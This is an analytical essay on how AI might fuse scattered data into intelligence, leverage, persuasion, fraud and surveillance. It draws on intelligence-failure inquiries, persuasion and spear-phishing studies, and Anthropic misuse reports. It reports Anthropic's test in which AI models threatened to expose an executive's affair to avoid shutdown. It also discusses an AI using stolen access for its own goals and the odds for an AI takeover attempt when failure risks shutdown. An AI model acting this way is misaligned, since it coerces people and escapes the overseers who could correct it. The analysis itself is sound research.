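| Bounces between corrections | Precision needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 mm |
| 3 | 0.08 mm |
| 6 | 0.00064 mm |
| 12 | 0.00000004 mm, less than the width of an atom |

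A player with an ordinary camera and fast enough controls could keep the ball between the discs indefinitely by correcting its path after every bounce. The AI Impacts page makes the related point that people can partly influence the weather by seeding clouds if they keep adjusting what they do each day.

Chaos therefore seriously hinders a plan that someone starts and then leaves alone, but it is much less of a problem for an agent that can watch the results and respond. Such an agent needs fresh data and a way to act on it throughout, and each new action gives people another chance to notice what it is doing.

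## Why intelligence agencies missed attacks they had data on

Intelligence agencies have long tried to combine scattered reports into a picture that someone can act on, which is also what the warnings about AI describe. They call this intelligence fusion. After a surprise attack, investigators can often find out which reports the agencies held and what happened to each one, so their inquiries are good evidence of where the process fails.

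### Pearl Harbor

American codebreakers were reading Japan's diplomatic messages before Japan attacked the US fleet in Hawaii in December 1941. A September message asked the Japanese consulate in Honolulu to divide the harbour into areas and report which ships were in each. Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962), which drew on the record of a congressional inquiry, made this message a standard example of a signal, meaning evidence of the real danger. She called irrelevant or misleading evidence noise, and argued that there was too much of it for anyone to pick out the signals.

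Tokyo was also asking about ships in other ports, so the Honolulu message was weaker evidence of an attack than it seems in hindsight. Suppose an analyst had put the chance of an attack on Pearl Harbor at 5%, and that Tokyo was certain to ask about any port it planned to attack and asked about half of the others. The message would then double the odds, raising the chance to only about 10%.

The historian David Kahn later disagreed with Wohlstetter, arguing that the signals were missing, since no intercepted message mentioned an attack on Pearl Harbor. If Wohlstetter was right, an AI that read faster and more carefully might have seen the attack coming, but if Kahn was right, it would have had little to find. A failure of imagination also contributed. According to Joel Brenner's *Myth of the AI Oracle* (2026), senior US officers refused in 1941 to run a war game about an attack on Pearl Harbor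 because they thought it too improbable.

### September 11

By early 2000, the CIA knew that Khalid al-Mihdhar, a future September 11 hijacker, had a US visa. It didn't tell the FBI or put him on a watchlist, according to earlier inquiries summarised by the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (2014), an independent US agency that reviews counterterrorism programmes. Al-Mihdhar and another hijacker, Nawaf al-Hazmi, lived in San Diego with a long-time FBI informant. Al-Mihdhar left the country in June 2000 and could return in 2001 because he still wasn't on a watchlist. That year, the CIA, the FBI or both had four more chances to look for the two men.

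The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, had also listened to calls between an al-Qaeda safe house in Yemen and a man called Khalid, but it didn't have his phone number, so it didn't know he was in California. Officials later argued that a database of all American phone records would have revealed this. The board replied that the NSA already knew the safe house's number, so the government could have asked phone companies for the records of that number alone.

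The main failure was that the FBI lacked access to information the CIA held. An AI that could read both agencies' files would probably have made the connection, but an FBI agent might also have made it if the CIA had told them about the visa.

### The Christmas Day bomb

In response to September 11, Congress created the National Counterterrorism Center (NCTC) to bring together everything the government knows about terrorism. Yet on 25 December 2009, Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab, a 23-year-old Nigerian, still boarded a flight from Amsterdam to Detroit with a bomb, which caught fire instead of exploding.

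Abdulmutallab's father had visited the US embassy in Nigeria on 18 November, worried that extremists were influencing his son and that his son planned to go to Yemen. Embassy officials recommended putting Abdulmutallab on the No Fly List. Agencies also held reports about attack plans by al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen, some of which partly identified him.

The best-known mistake is a misspelling. The State Department searched for Abdulmutallab's name but missed his US visa, largely because of a spelling error in its database (KPBS, 2010). The officer could have searched by passport number or with a tool that tolerates different spellings. Either would probably have found the visa, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on the Attempted Terrorist Attack on Northwest Airlines Flight 253* (2010).

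Finding the visa might not have been enough. A White House review (2010) concluded that officials would have revoked it only if Abdulmutallab had been on a watchlist. The Senate committee thought the State Department should have revoked it anyway.

The committee listed 14 points of failure. They fall roughly into six groups, though some would fit more than one.

| What went wrong | Points | Example |
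|---|---|---|
| Reports didn't reach people who needed them | 3 | A wrongly configured account kept an FBI analyst from seeing relevant reports |
| Nobody searched far enough | 3 | A CIA office ran a limited name search that missed the key reports |
| Analysts didn't connect the reports | 3 | The NCTC didn't link the father's warning to the other reports |
| Officials didn't act on what they had | 3 | The State Department left the visa in place |
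| An agency didn't collect what it could have | 1 | The NSA passed up chances to learn more |
| Analysts were watching for something else | 1 | They focused on attacks inside Yemen |

The two inquiries disagree about whether a failure to share information was a cause. The White House ruled it out because the relevant analysts could have opened the reports they needed, but the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence found that the CIA didn't send out one key report until after the attack. The White House seems right about most of the evidence, which both the CIA and the NCTC could see.

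Those analysts had a problem closer to Wohlstetter's. KPBS reported that dozens of NCTC staff handled thousands of names a day. If 50 people handled 3,000 names in an eight-hour day, each name would get eight minutes. The NCTC also had no software that could follow every lead, so analysts had to search several databases and remember what they had read. Access to more reports had reduced the problem of missing information but left them with more to sort through.

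### The Hamas attack of 7 October 2023

Israel's military published its main inquiries into the October 7, 2023 attack in February 2025, and the security service Shin Bet published a summary of its own inquiry in March. Both acknowledged that Israel had obtained a Hamas plan for a large raid, which Israeli officials called Jericho Wall, and hadn't treated it as a realistic threat. The prevailing view was that Hamas didn't want a major war. On the night before the attack, Israeli intelligence noticed that Hamas members had activated dozens of Israeli SIM cards, but officers concluded that this could have an innocent explanation.

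At least one person had connected the evidence. The New York Times reported in November 2023 that an analyst in Israel's signals intelligence unit had warned in July that a Hamas exercise closely matched the group's attack plan, and that a colonel had dismissed the scenario as imaginary. An AI could also have noticed the resemblance, but it would still have had to convince the colonel.

### A warning that was right

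US agencies did much better before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. They identified the likely invasion, its rough timing and plausible plans of attack, according to a former Defense Intelligence Agency official writing in The Cipher Brief. The CIA's director flew to Moscow to deliver the warning, and the US government released an unusual amount of secret intelligence. Britain also published intelligence, including an alleged Russian plan to install a friendly government in Kyiv.

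Other governments saw some of the same evidence and drew a different conclusion. France's top general later said that French intelligence had expected the enormous cost of conquering Ukraine to deter Russia. The Americans wrongly expected Kyiv to fall within days of an invasion. Ikani (2025) argues in *Beyond the Binary* that a warning's success is a matter of degree, and that analysis, communication and political response should be judged separately.

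The political response to the Ukraine warning was weaker than the analysis. Governments imposed the most important sanctions and greatly increased weapons deliveries only after the invasion, though nobody knows whether acting earlier would have stopped it. A writer in The Cipher Brief thinks analysis is rarely the bottleneck. This is a convenient conclusion for someone who spent nearly three decades in intelligence, and Pearl Harbor and the Christmas Day attack don't fit it well. But the writer's explanation for inaction is plausible: a politician who acts on a false warning suffers visible personal consequences, while many people share the blame for ignoring a true one.

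Suppose acting would prevent an attack. If a false alarm costs a leader 10 units and an ignored attack costs that leader 20, the leader will act only when the probability of attack is above

10 / (10 + 20) ≈ 33%

If the attack would cost the country 1,000 units and the false alarm 10, the country would want action at any probability above

10 / (10 + 1,000) ≈ 1%

An AI that correctly raised the estimate from 5% to 25% would have given the leader valuable information, but it wouldn't have changed the decision.

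### Fusion centres

After September 11, the United States also set up fusion centres, state and local offices that share intelligence with federal agencies and analyse reports of suspicious activity. A Senate subcommittee examined them for two years and found that they had done little to combat terrorism, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anti-terror data centers criticized* (2012).

The subcommittee reviewed 610 reports that the centres filed over about a year. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) never published 188 of them, often because they contained nothing useful or might have broken rules that protect civil liberties. One was about a Muslim group's list of recommended books. The subcommittee found no report that uncovered a terrorist threat or helped to disrupt an active plot. It also found that DHS didn't know what the centres cost, with estimates of federal spending ranging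 from under $300 million to $1.4 billion, as reported in Security Magazine's *Senate Report Investigates Costly DHS Fusion Centers*.

DHS replied that the findings were outdated and inaccurate, and ignored how local governments benefit from working with federal intelligence officials. The subcommittee's parent committee denounced the report and said that the centres had played a "significant role in many recent terrorism cases", according to Dansky (2012). The centres' written reports were a large part of what they contributed to federal intelligence, and many only added noise, though counting reports does miss other benefits, such as a phone call between two police forces.

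### The phone records programme

The NSA's bulk phone records programme tested data aggregation on a far larger scale. It collected records of nearly all calls handled by certain US phone companies, including the numbers, times and durations but not what anyone said. Analysts could start from a number they had reason to link to terrorism and look up its contacts, then their contacts, then the contacts of those contacts. If each number had 100 contacts and none overlapped, this would cover about a million numbers.

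After Edward Snowden revealed the phone records programme in 2013, officials listed 54 counterterrorism successes from two surveillance programmes, including 12 that had used the phone records. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which had access to classified material, studied those 12 cases and counted what the records had contributed, and one case could count more than once.

| What the phone records did | Cases |
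|---|---|
| Added or confirmed details about known suspects or plots | 7 |
| Indicated that a foreign suspect or plot had no US connection | 5 |
| Gave the FBI quick leads in an urgent case | 4 |
| Helped identify an unknown suspect | 1 |
| Revealed that a known suspect had entered the country | 0 |
| Directly helped discover a plot | 0 |
| Directly helped disrupt a plot | 0 |

The one unknown suspect was Basaaly Moalin of San Diego, who had sent money to the Somali group al-Shabaab and wasn't planning an attack. The FBI had investigated him before, and his phone number was already linked to its open investigations, so it might have found him anyway. In 2020, a federal appeals court ruled that the programme had been unlawful and that officials' public claims about its role in his case didn't match the classified record.

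Officials had credited both the phone records and the fusion centres with helping to stop a 2009 plot to bomb the New York subway. By the board's account, the NSA found the plot by monitoring the email of an al-Qaeda courier in Pakistan, whom Najibullah Zazi had asked for advice on mixing explosives. The phone records later supplied a new phone number for an accomplice the FBI already knew about. Following a known suspect's contacts, as Jonas and Harper had recommended, worked much better here than collecting everyone's records.

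The White House rejected the board's criticism, according to Dice's *White House Rejects Agency's Slam of NSA Snooping* (2014). Two of the board's five members also disagreed with its call to end the programme and with parts of its analysis, its chairman told Congress in *Statement of David Medine* (2014). Some officials compared the programme to fire insurance, which can be worth having even if there has never been a fire.

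The insurance argument has some merit, because finding no plots in seven years is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.4 a year, or one plot every two or three years. But the programme was running at the time of the subway plot, the Christmas Day attack and the attempted Times Square bombing of 2010, and the board pointed out that it had given no advance notice of any of them.

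The board also noted that phone records had barely helped to find unknown terrorists, even though they can reveal a great deal about an innocent person's relationships and habits. An official needs a phone number to start a search, and can get one for a particular journalist but not for an unknown plotter.

### Which failures would better AI prevent?

AI would help most where an agency already holds the evidence and lacks the time to read it or the software to connect it.

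| Cause | Example | Would better AI help? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never collected | No intercept named Pearl Harbor as the target | Very little | Analysis can't add information that the records don't contain |
| Not shared | The CIA didn't tell the FBI about al-Mihdhar | Only if it can read both agencies' files | Having the reports on FBI systems didn't help the analyst who couldn't open them |
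| Not matched | Abdulmutallab's misspelled name | Yes | Language models match inconsistent names far better than older software, though they still make false links |
| Drowned in noise | Reports about Yemen in 2009 | Yes, probably a lot | AI agents answer about 90% of hard web search questions, but those questions tell them what to look for |
| Misread | The Hamas plan | Perhaps | AI forecasts now come close to the best human ones, but an analyst had already made the right connection |
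| Deception by an adversary | Egypt's exercises before the 1973 war | It could help or hurt | Misleading documents made models abandon answers they had right |
| Warning not acted on | Ukraine in 2022 | Very little | The warning was already clear and correct |

The Christmas Day case best supports the argument that AI could have helped. A system could have compared the father's warning with every report that partly described a Nigerian recruit, without waiting for an analyst to remember one, and repeated the search whenever a new report arrived. Reading the files of a few thousand people a day would be cheap at current prices. But the system would have had to produce few enough false alarms for officials to take this one seriously, and the inquiries contain no figures for estimating how many it would have produced.

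### When the adversary supplies the data

Before Egypt attacked Israel across the Suez Canal in October 1973, it held repeated military exercises near the canal. Each exercise that ended peacefully made the next look less alarming. A simple forecasting formula, Laplace's rule of succession, shows how this works. After n exercises and no attacks, it estimates the chance that the next exercise is an attack as

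1 / (n + 2)

After 20 harmless exercises, the rule gives about a 4.5% chance that the next one is an attack. The rule assumes that past and future exercises are alike, but Egypt chose which one would be the attack.

Brenner describes a related problem called Handel's paradox. A very risky attack seems unlikely, so the defender prepares less for it, which makes the attack less risky. He accepts that developers can train an AI to consider the paradox, but the attacker can also take that training into account.

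An adversary can also tamper with the model by planting false examples in its training data, which *Policy Roundtable Artificial Intelligence and International Security* discusses as data poisoning. AI makes it easier to plant false reports that agree with one another, so sources that the adversary can't easily control, such as satellite photographs or well-placed spies, become more valuable. AI can help analysts decide where to look for such evidence, but someone still has to collect it.

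### Will AI end surprise?

Brenner, a former head of US counterintelligence policy, argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Surprise* (2025) that AI will improve planning and short-term political forecasts but won't eliminate strategic surprise. Agencies will still lack data on hard targets such as North Korea, and laws and secrecy rules will restrict access to some of the data they have. Leaders will also continue to misread or politicise what they learn.

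In a later summary, Brenner adds that learning from the past can mislead. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, US spy planes stayed away from Cuba for 38 days because of a political dispute. Without photographs, CIA analysts wrongly concluded that the Soviet Union hadn't put offensive missiles there, because it had never done such a thing before. Brenner thinks a system trained only on historical data would tend to make the same mistake. This is a fair worry about a statistical model of past crises, but a weaker one about an LLM, because an analyst can ask an LLM to argue that the Soviet Union is about to break with precedent. Someone still has to ask for that argument and take it seriously.

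Brenner also argues that politics is harder to predict than weather, because governments react to one another's preparations, while carrying an umbrella doesn't affect the rain. A correct warning can even look false afterward if it leads the defender to prepare and the attacker then calls off the attack.

Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy (2025) are more hopeful in *Applying AI to Strategic Warning*, written for the Special Competitive Studies Project, a US think tank, and Britain's Alan Turing Institute. They found in April 2025 that no AI system could reliably predict geopolitical crises, but they expected the next generation to give governments more time to respond. They think AI could track the conditions that make conflict likely and predict what might immediately follow a shock. They compare this to monitoring dry wood and predicting a forest fire's path without knowing when someone will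 strike the match.

The report describes existing models that score a country's risk of instability years ahead, forecast the outcome of a scheduled event such as an election months ahead, or predict where something will happen days or weeks ahead. The longest-range forecasts can be the least useful, because most policymakers already know, for example, that Niger is less stable than Denmark. The report's most encouraging examples are a company's reportedly accurate predictions of the invasion of Ukraine and a US military system that predicted Taliban attacks. But it doesn't give their false alarm rates, which are needed to judge how useful the predictions were.

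Balakrishnan and colleagues believe better data would solve many of the technical problems. Most existing collections contain at most a few hundred examples of conflict and instability. The researchers want tens of thousands, with consistent records of what triggered each one and what kept the peace elsewhere, as well as information on how leaders think. Such data would probably improve estimates of general risk. It would be less help in predicting a surprise attack that only a few people know about, and no help in predicting a decision that a leader hasn't yet made. The researchers accept that impulsive decisions will remain hard to predict.

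The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Brenner accepts that hours or days of extra warning are valuable, and the more hopeful writers don't promise that AI will end surprise. His claim that AI won't eliminate surprise would still be true if AI prevented nine out of ten surprises.

He also argues that surprise would become more likely if competing AI systems led a government to a consensus. At the time of the 2009 failure, the CIA and the NCTC had overlapping duties so that one could catch what the other missed. This works only if their mistakes are independent, and they wouldn't be if both agencies relied on the same model. Data brokers that copy one another have the same problem. Human analysts can have it too, as in 2009, when both agencies were concentrating on attacks inside Yemen.

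### Failures are a biased sample

Famous failures make intelligence agencies look worse than they are. Ikani notes that researchers have concentrated on isolated failures, and a plot that the police quietly stop rarely leads to an inquiry. The White House wrote that analysts had helped prevent many attacks that the public will never hear about. Outsiders can't check this claim, and agencies are also selective about which successes they publicize, as the list of 54 showed.

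The inquiries are also poor evidence of how well a better system would have worked, because they start with the attacker and trace the evidence backwards. They can show that an agency missed a real attacker, but they don't count the people with similar files who never attacked anyone. Officials told the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence that the reports relevant to Abdulmutallab were among thousands of others, and that other threats had seemed more urgent. A fair test would give an AI everything the agencies held the day before his flight and count how many harmless people it ranked above him.

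## Turning knowledge into influence, money or coercion

A government can often act at once on what it learns about a person, because it already controls police, borders and benefits. Anyone else who has pieced together a profile and linked it to a name still needs a way to use it.

### When a fact gives leverage

Information is useful against someone only if it is true, or if that person believes it or expects others to. It must also be timely, and the holder must be able to act on it. For blackmail, it must not already be public.

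Suppose a developer wants a planning officer to approve a block of flats and buys a complete and correct file on her, covering her affair, her mortgage and the applications on her desk. The file doesn't help the developer, because her husband knows about the affair and the local paper has reported it, the developer has no influence over her bank, and a colleague took over the application last week. Her employer could do more with a tenth of the file, because it can dismiss her.

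For a threat to publish something, a short formula combines these conditions. A victim who cares only about cost will pay at most

(p − q) × L

where p is the chance of publication if the victim refuses, q is the chance if the victim pays, and L is the harm that publication would do. A company that expects $1 million of harm, with a 90% chance of publication if it refuses and 20% if it pays, would pay up to $700,000. If the data is already public, p and q are both 1 and the threat is worth nothing. The same is true if the thieves are known to publish whether or not they get paid. All three numbers are the victim's own estimates, so a convincing bluff works as well as a real secret.

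How much power a fact gives depends on whether its holder can act on it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on accounts the company banned, describes an operation aligned with the Chinese government that used Claude to profile Uyghurs in Syria. The operators collected messages from more than 100 WhatsApp groups, looked for people with money trouble or divided families, and picked out those with relatives still in Xinjiang. Anthropic points out that the operators could use those relatives as leverage only by working with China's domestic security services. A criminal without those ties could not have used the same list to coerce people in this way.

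### Persuasion

In the largest test so far, knowing about the listener made AI only slightly more persuasive, even though such knowledge can help a speaker choose the right argument. For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 LLMs, which tried to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The table shows how much further opinions moved when the researchers changed one thing about the AI.

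| Change | Extra shift in opinion (points) |
|---|---|
| A newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | 3.50 |
| A conversation with GPT-4o instead of a 200-word message | 2.94 |
| Choosing replies with a model trained to predict persuasion (open models) | 2.32 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.59 |
| Personal data about the listener | 0.43 |

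Personal data accounted for about a twentieth of the 9.4 points by which the average set-up moved opinions. None of the three methods tested for using it added more than one point. They ranged from telling the model the listener's starting opinion and reasons to training it on those and nine other facts, such as age and party.

That profile is thin compared with years of private messages, which might help more. The models could also learn about their listeners during the conversation, so a profile would add less. But the result counts against the common idea that an age, a party and a few opinions are enough to work out what would most easily persuade someone.

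*Sensed but Not Told* (2026) reviews the evidence on personalized persuasion and finds it mixed. Messages fitted to a person's personality or values can do better than generic ones, but other large studies found that such targeting added little to a strong generic message. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Salvi and colleagues as evidence that personalization raises the odds of persuasion by 81.2%. But that experiment compared GPT-4, given facts about its opponent, with human debaters who had none, so the figure combines the effect of the facts with the effect of using GPT-4.

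AI can persuade very well without a profile of the person it is talking to. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI models with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters helped choose the topics, spent about eight paid hours preparing and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than they did. After 43 of the debaters had practised against the AI and studied its replies, they tried again, and the AI moved opinions 4.1 points further.

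The AI wrote an average of 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. Its lead over the coached debaters disappeared when the researchers limited it to human length and speed, so its advantage came from how much it could say about the topic. In a separate test with real money, the AI was more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to donate to Save the Children.

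Persuasion doesn't depend much on accurate knowledge of the topic either. In the 2025 experiments, telling the newer GPT-4o to use facts and evidence made it more persuasive but lowered the share of accurate claims from 78% to 62%. The false claims probably weren't what persuaded people, since telling another model to make things up didn't make it more persuasive.

These experiments paid people to take part, but outside them an AI has to find people who will listen. Anthropic banned a French advertising agency's account that had used Claude to fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles in some 20 languages. Most of the articles Anthropic identified drew little visible response. The influence operations in Anthropic's report that reached the most real people used state media, including radio and television.

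### Fraud

A fraudster may need only a person's name, job and current project to make a false message look routine, and a public staff page may list all three. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) tested how well AI could find and use such details. The researchers recruited 101 people, mostly through universities, and told them to expect marketing emails. An AI agent searched the web for information about each target and wrote a profile, which a model then used to write a tailored email.

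| Email | Recipients who clicked the link |
|---|---|
| Ordinary phishing email | 12% |
| Written by human experts | 54% |
| Written by AI from a profile | 54% |
| The same, with human corrections | 56% |

The profiles were accurate and useful for 88% of targets. For another 8%, the agent found the right person but little information, and for 4% it profiled somebody else. Mistaken identity was rare, but the participants had told the researchers their field and where they worked or studied, which made it easy to rule out people with the same name.

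The AI's tie with human experts is weaker evidence for profiling than it looks, because the experts sent everyone in their group the same email, an invitation to join a research project. A sender who knew only that the targets were students and researchers therefore did as well as an AI with a profile of each one. Each group also had only about 25 people, so a rate of 54% could easily be off by 20 points. The evidence that AI saves labor is much clearer. Researching and writing a personal email by hand took about 34 minutes, while the AI did it for about four cents. *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) reports the same click rates in a journal, so it isn't a replication.

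A much larger test has since given less dramatic results. For *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) worked with a German university that was training its 7,741 staff to recognise phishing. Their system started with only email addresses and used small models that run on an attacker's own hardware. About 10% of recipients clicked on the AI's tailored emails, compared with 3.9% for generic ones.

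Tailoring therefore seems to have nearly tripled the click rate, but the two groups of recipients differed. The tailored emails went only to people with some public information online, while 86% of the generic ones went to people with none. The researchers also sent generic emails to about 600 people with public information, which allows a fairer comparison.

| Public information about the recipient | AI-tailored email | Generic email by AI | Generic email by a human |
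|---|---|---|---|
| Least | 12.7% | 7.6% | 3.3% |
| Medium | 12.1% | 7.2% | 6.1% |
| Most | 6.3% | 5.6% | 5.3% |

About 6% of these people clicked on a generic email, so tailoring less than doubled the rate. Tailoring made almost no difference for people with the most public information about them. Czybik and colleagues found that the models paraphrased long profiles and drifted from the specific details that would have made an email convincing.

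A human phishing researcher did far better than the small models with the same kind of material. The researcher spent five minutes reading about each of 100 targets and two minutes writing each email, and 24% of recipients clicked. Stronger models would probably close some of this gap, because the small models had the information but used it badly. In record linkage, better reading helped little because the fields contained so little information.

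The AI was far cheaper per click, despite its lower success rate. Its emails cost $0.03 each, or about 30 cents per click, while the human needed about half an hour of work per click. A phisher doesn't need most targets to click. But after a click, the attacker still has to get a password or a payment and move the money before a bank stops it.

Personal details can make a phishing email more persuasive, but wrong details can be worse than none. In *Engineered Persuasion* (2026), Francia, Hansen and colleagues asked 180 American workers to rate simulated phishing emails that GPT-4o had written with increasing amounts of information about their jobs. The emails ranged from naming only the workplace to mentioning a colleague and a shared project. Each of the three steps up in detail raised by 28% the odds that people said they would click, so together they roughly doubled the odds (1.28³ ≈ 2.1).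 But incorrect or vague details made people suspicious, as did details that didn't suit an email. The participants knew that the emails were fake. They had also supplied the facts themselves, so a fraudster working from a data broker's file would presumably make more of these mistakes.

Some frauds need almost no prior knowledge of the victims, because the victims supply it. Anthropic found a Chinese app studio that ran more than 20 dating apps on which most of the supposed people were Claude. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 invented characters exchanged messages with at least 25,000 users, who paid to keep talking. The studio still had to hire real people, about one for every three AI characters, to appear on video calls and follow users on social media.

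### Extortion with stolen data

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to steal organisations' data and extort them on a large scale. The 17 targets included government bodies, healthcare providers and emergency services, and the demands reached $500,000, according to heise online's *Threat report*. Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Report Shows Bad Actors Abusing Claude in Attacks* (2025) reports that Claude helped choose which files to take, read the victims' financial records to set the ransoms, and wrote demands that played on each victim's fears.

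The AI was estimating L in the formula above (the harm to the victim) and how much the victim could pay. An accountant could have made the same estimates, but probably not for 17 organisations in a month. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said that one person could now do what might once have taken a team of skilled attackers, according to OODA Loop's *Vibe hacking is now a top AI threat*.

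Anthropic's September 2026 report describes larger thefts. Suspected affiliates of the criminal group ShinyHunters took more than a terabyte from a technology company, including millions of payment card records, and put it on a public website to pressure the company to pay. Another attacker stole about 26 gigabytes from a single victim and sought between $1.5 million and $2.5 million, either as a ransom or by selling the data, but may have received far less.

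Even in the most automated cases, people generally kept control of choosing targets, reviewing the results and turning them into money. Anthropic thinks that AI has greatly reduced the cost of an attack while leaving the possible payoff about the same. This would make more victims worth attacking without making any one of them easier to coerce. The company chose its most notable cases and sees only the misuse of its own models, so its report can't show how common such misuse is.

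These thieves' victims had already gathered the data in one place, so the thieves didn't need to combine scattered records. They just threatened to publish or sell what they had taken. A French-speaking activist came much closer to the data aggregation that Amodei warned about. This person used Claude to break into at least 14 organisations, many of them connected to European politics, and merged the stolen files with tens of millions of rows from older leaks. The activist then put the data into a search engine on the dark web, where anyone could look up supporters of a political movement by name. One person had built a system that could expose thousands of people to harassment or worse, though anyone who wanted to hurt them would still have to act on what they found.

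### The blackmail test

In 2025, Anthropic tested whether AI models would use compromising information on their own initiative. It gave models control of an email account at a fictional company. The messages showed that an executive planned to shut the model down and was having an affair. Some models threatened to reveal the affair unless he changed his mind. In an account partly reprinted in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), Anthropic reported that models from every major developer it tested were willing to take harmful actions of this general kind in at least some cases. It attributed this to deliberate reasoning rather than confusion. At the time, the company knew of no such case in real use.

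The scenario supplied every condition for leverage. The secret was true as far as the model could tell, few people knew it, the shutdown was close, and the model had an email account to send the threat from. The model didn't have to search a billion documents, work out which of several people with the same name was having the affair, or decide whether a rumour was true. The test therefore mainly measured whether the model would use the secret, and provides little evidence of how well an AI could find one in scattered data.

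An invented setting is a reasonable way to test whether a model is willing to blackmail someone, since running the experiment on a real executive would be unethical. One clear case disproves the claim that a model would never do it. But the scenario was built to tempt the model, so the rate of blackmail in it can't show how often blackmail would happen at work, where a model would rarely find such a useful secret and would usually have other options. A model may also behave differently if it suspects a test. The experiment couldn't show whether the threat would have worked, because no real executive received it. A real one might have confessed to his wife, called the police or switched the system off sooner.

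### What data doesn't supply

Someone who knows everything about a target may still lack money, physical access, allies, practical skill, or enough time before others respond. Some of the best-informed operations in Anthropic's report depended on such resources. The group that profiled Uyghurs in Syria offered payment for information about armed units. Claude did most of the engineering on a surveillance system that a consultant built for Mali's intelligence service. But the system was designed to collect data from all three national phone networks, which requires a government's authority or a very large break-in.

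Practical skill is hard to get from documents alone. A group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for a rocket, then fired one. The test appears to have failed, and within hours the group asked Claude why. An AI could help them understand the failure, but the group still had to build and fire another rocket to find out whether the correction worked.

The best reply is that AI agents increasingly come with some of these resources. A company that lets an agent handle its email, cloud servers and payments has already given it access, money and a trusted name. The agent in the blackmail test had an email account because it needed one to do its job, as a real agent would. Much as the dating studio hired people for video calls, an agent with a payment account could also hire people for physical tasks, and they might not know what the work was for.

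When affiliates of the criminal group ShinyHunters found a victim's keys to an AI service, they used the keys to run further attacks, so the victim paid for the computing and the activity appeared under the victim's name. One stolen key lasted about three weeks. The French-speaking activist used only stolen keys for a month of work. People chose the goals in these cases, but the same keys would be just as useful to an AI system pursuing a goal of its own.

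Unlike a government's police force, this kind of access lasts only until someone cancels it, for example by changing a password. How much that protects a victim depends on how quickly the victim cancels the access and how quickly the intruder uses it. In one of the ShinyHunters break-ins, the attackers went from a single stolen credential to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours.

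## How much error surveillance and takeover can tolerate

An error rate that ruins one plan may hardly affect another. As in the earlier example, a plan with five independent steps that each work 90% of the time succeeds only 59% of the time. An intruder who needs a way into any one of 100 companies can manage with far worse odds. With a 5% chance at each company, the chance of at least one success is

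1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.4%

This assumes that failures cost nothing. In practice, a failed attempt may lead to an arrest, a changed password or, for an AI, a shutdown. Let p be the chance that an attempt succeeds and c the chance that a failed attempt ends the whole campaign. An attacker who keeps trying either succeeds at once or fails, survives and is back at the start. The overall chance of success, S, is therefore

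S = p + (1 − p)(1 − c)S

which gives

S = p / (p + (1 − p)c)

| Chance that a failure ends the campaign | p = 5% | p = 20% | p = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2% | 72% | 93% | 98% |
| 20% | 21% | 56% | 83% |

Good information about a target raises p. The table shows that this helps most when failures are dangerous, and doesn't help someone who can fail without consequences and has unlimited time.

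### Errors that occur together

These figures also assume that attempts succeed or fail independently. Suppose instead that the intruder relies on one flaw in a widely used program, and there is an even chance that the supplier has already fixed it everywhere. If not, the method works at 10% of companies. The average chance at any one company is still 5%, but even if failures carry no penalty, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is only about half. If the method works either everywhere or nowhere, 100 attempts are no more likely to produce a success than one.

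By contrast, shared failures make a plan that needs every step more likely to succeed. If each of five steps works 90% of the time, the plan works 90% of the time when the steps always fail together, but only 50% of the time when no two ever do. For example, a burglar whose five steps all depend on one floor plan will get them all right if the floor plan is accurate.

### Three aims of surveillance

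Surveillance of one known person can tolerate a lot of missing data. A watcher who misses a tenth of the target's journeys can still learn the target's routine, and can check doubtful records against what the target does. The watcher also starts with a name, so there is no base-rate problem. Kimery (2026) reports in *ICE observer lawsuit shows how Palantir records can feed border screening, analytics* that court records in Maine show how US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) data on a person can feed into border screening. Once that link exists, no one needs to find the person again.

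How hard it is to find unknown dissidents depends on who counts as one. Suppose a system recognises 80% of the people it looks for and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. If it looks for opponents of the government, and they make up 10% of the population, 64% of the people it flags are opponents. If it looks only for organisers, and one person in 10,000 is an organiser, about one in 600 of the people it flags is an organiser. The base-rate argument against searching for terrorists, that they are so rare that most flags will be wrong, is therefore much weaker for ordinary dissenters, because there are so many of them.

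A government can also accept low precision if acting on a flag is easy. Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies* cites reports that the US government used AI in early 2025 to review the social media accounts of student visa holders. Revoking a visa requires much less proof than convicting someone of a crime.

Intimidation needs the least accuracy about individuals, because people only have to believe that the state may be watching and may act on what it sees.

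### Xinjiang's policing platform

The best-documented case is Xinjiang, in north-western China, where about 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims live. Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* cites estimates that the authorities were holding up to a million people. Police there use the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP), which combines data from checkpoints, cameras, phones and police interviews and lists people it rates as suspicious.

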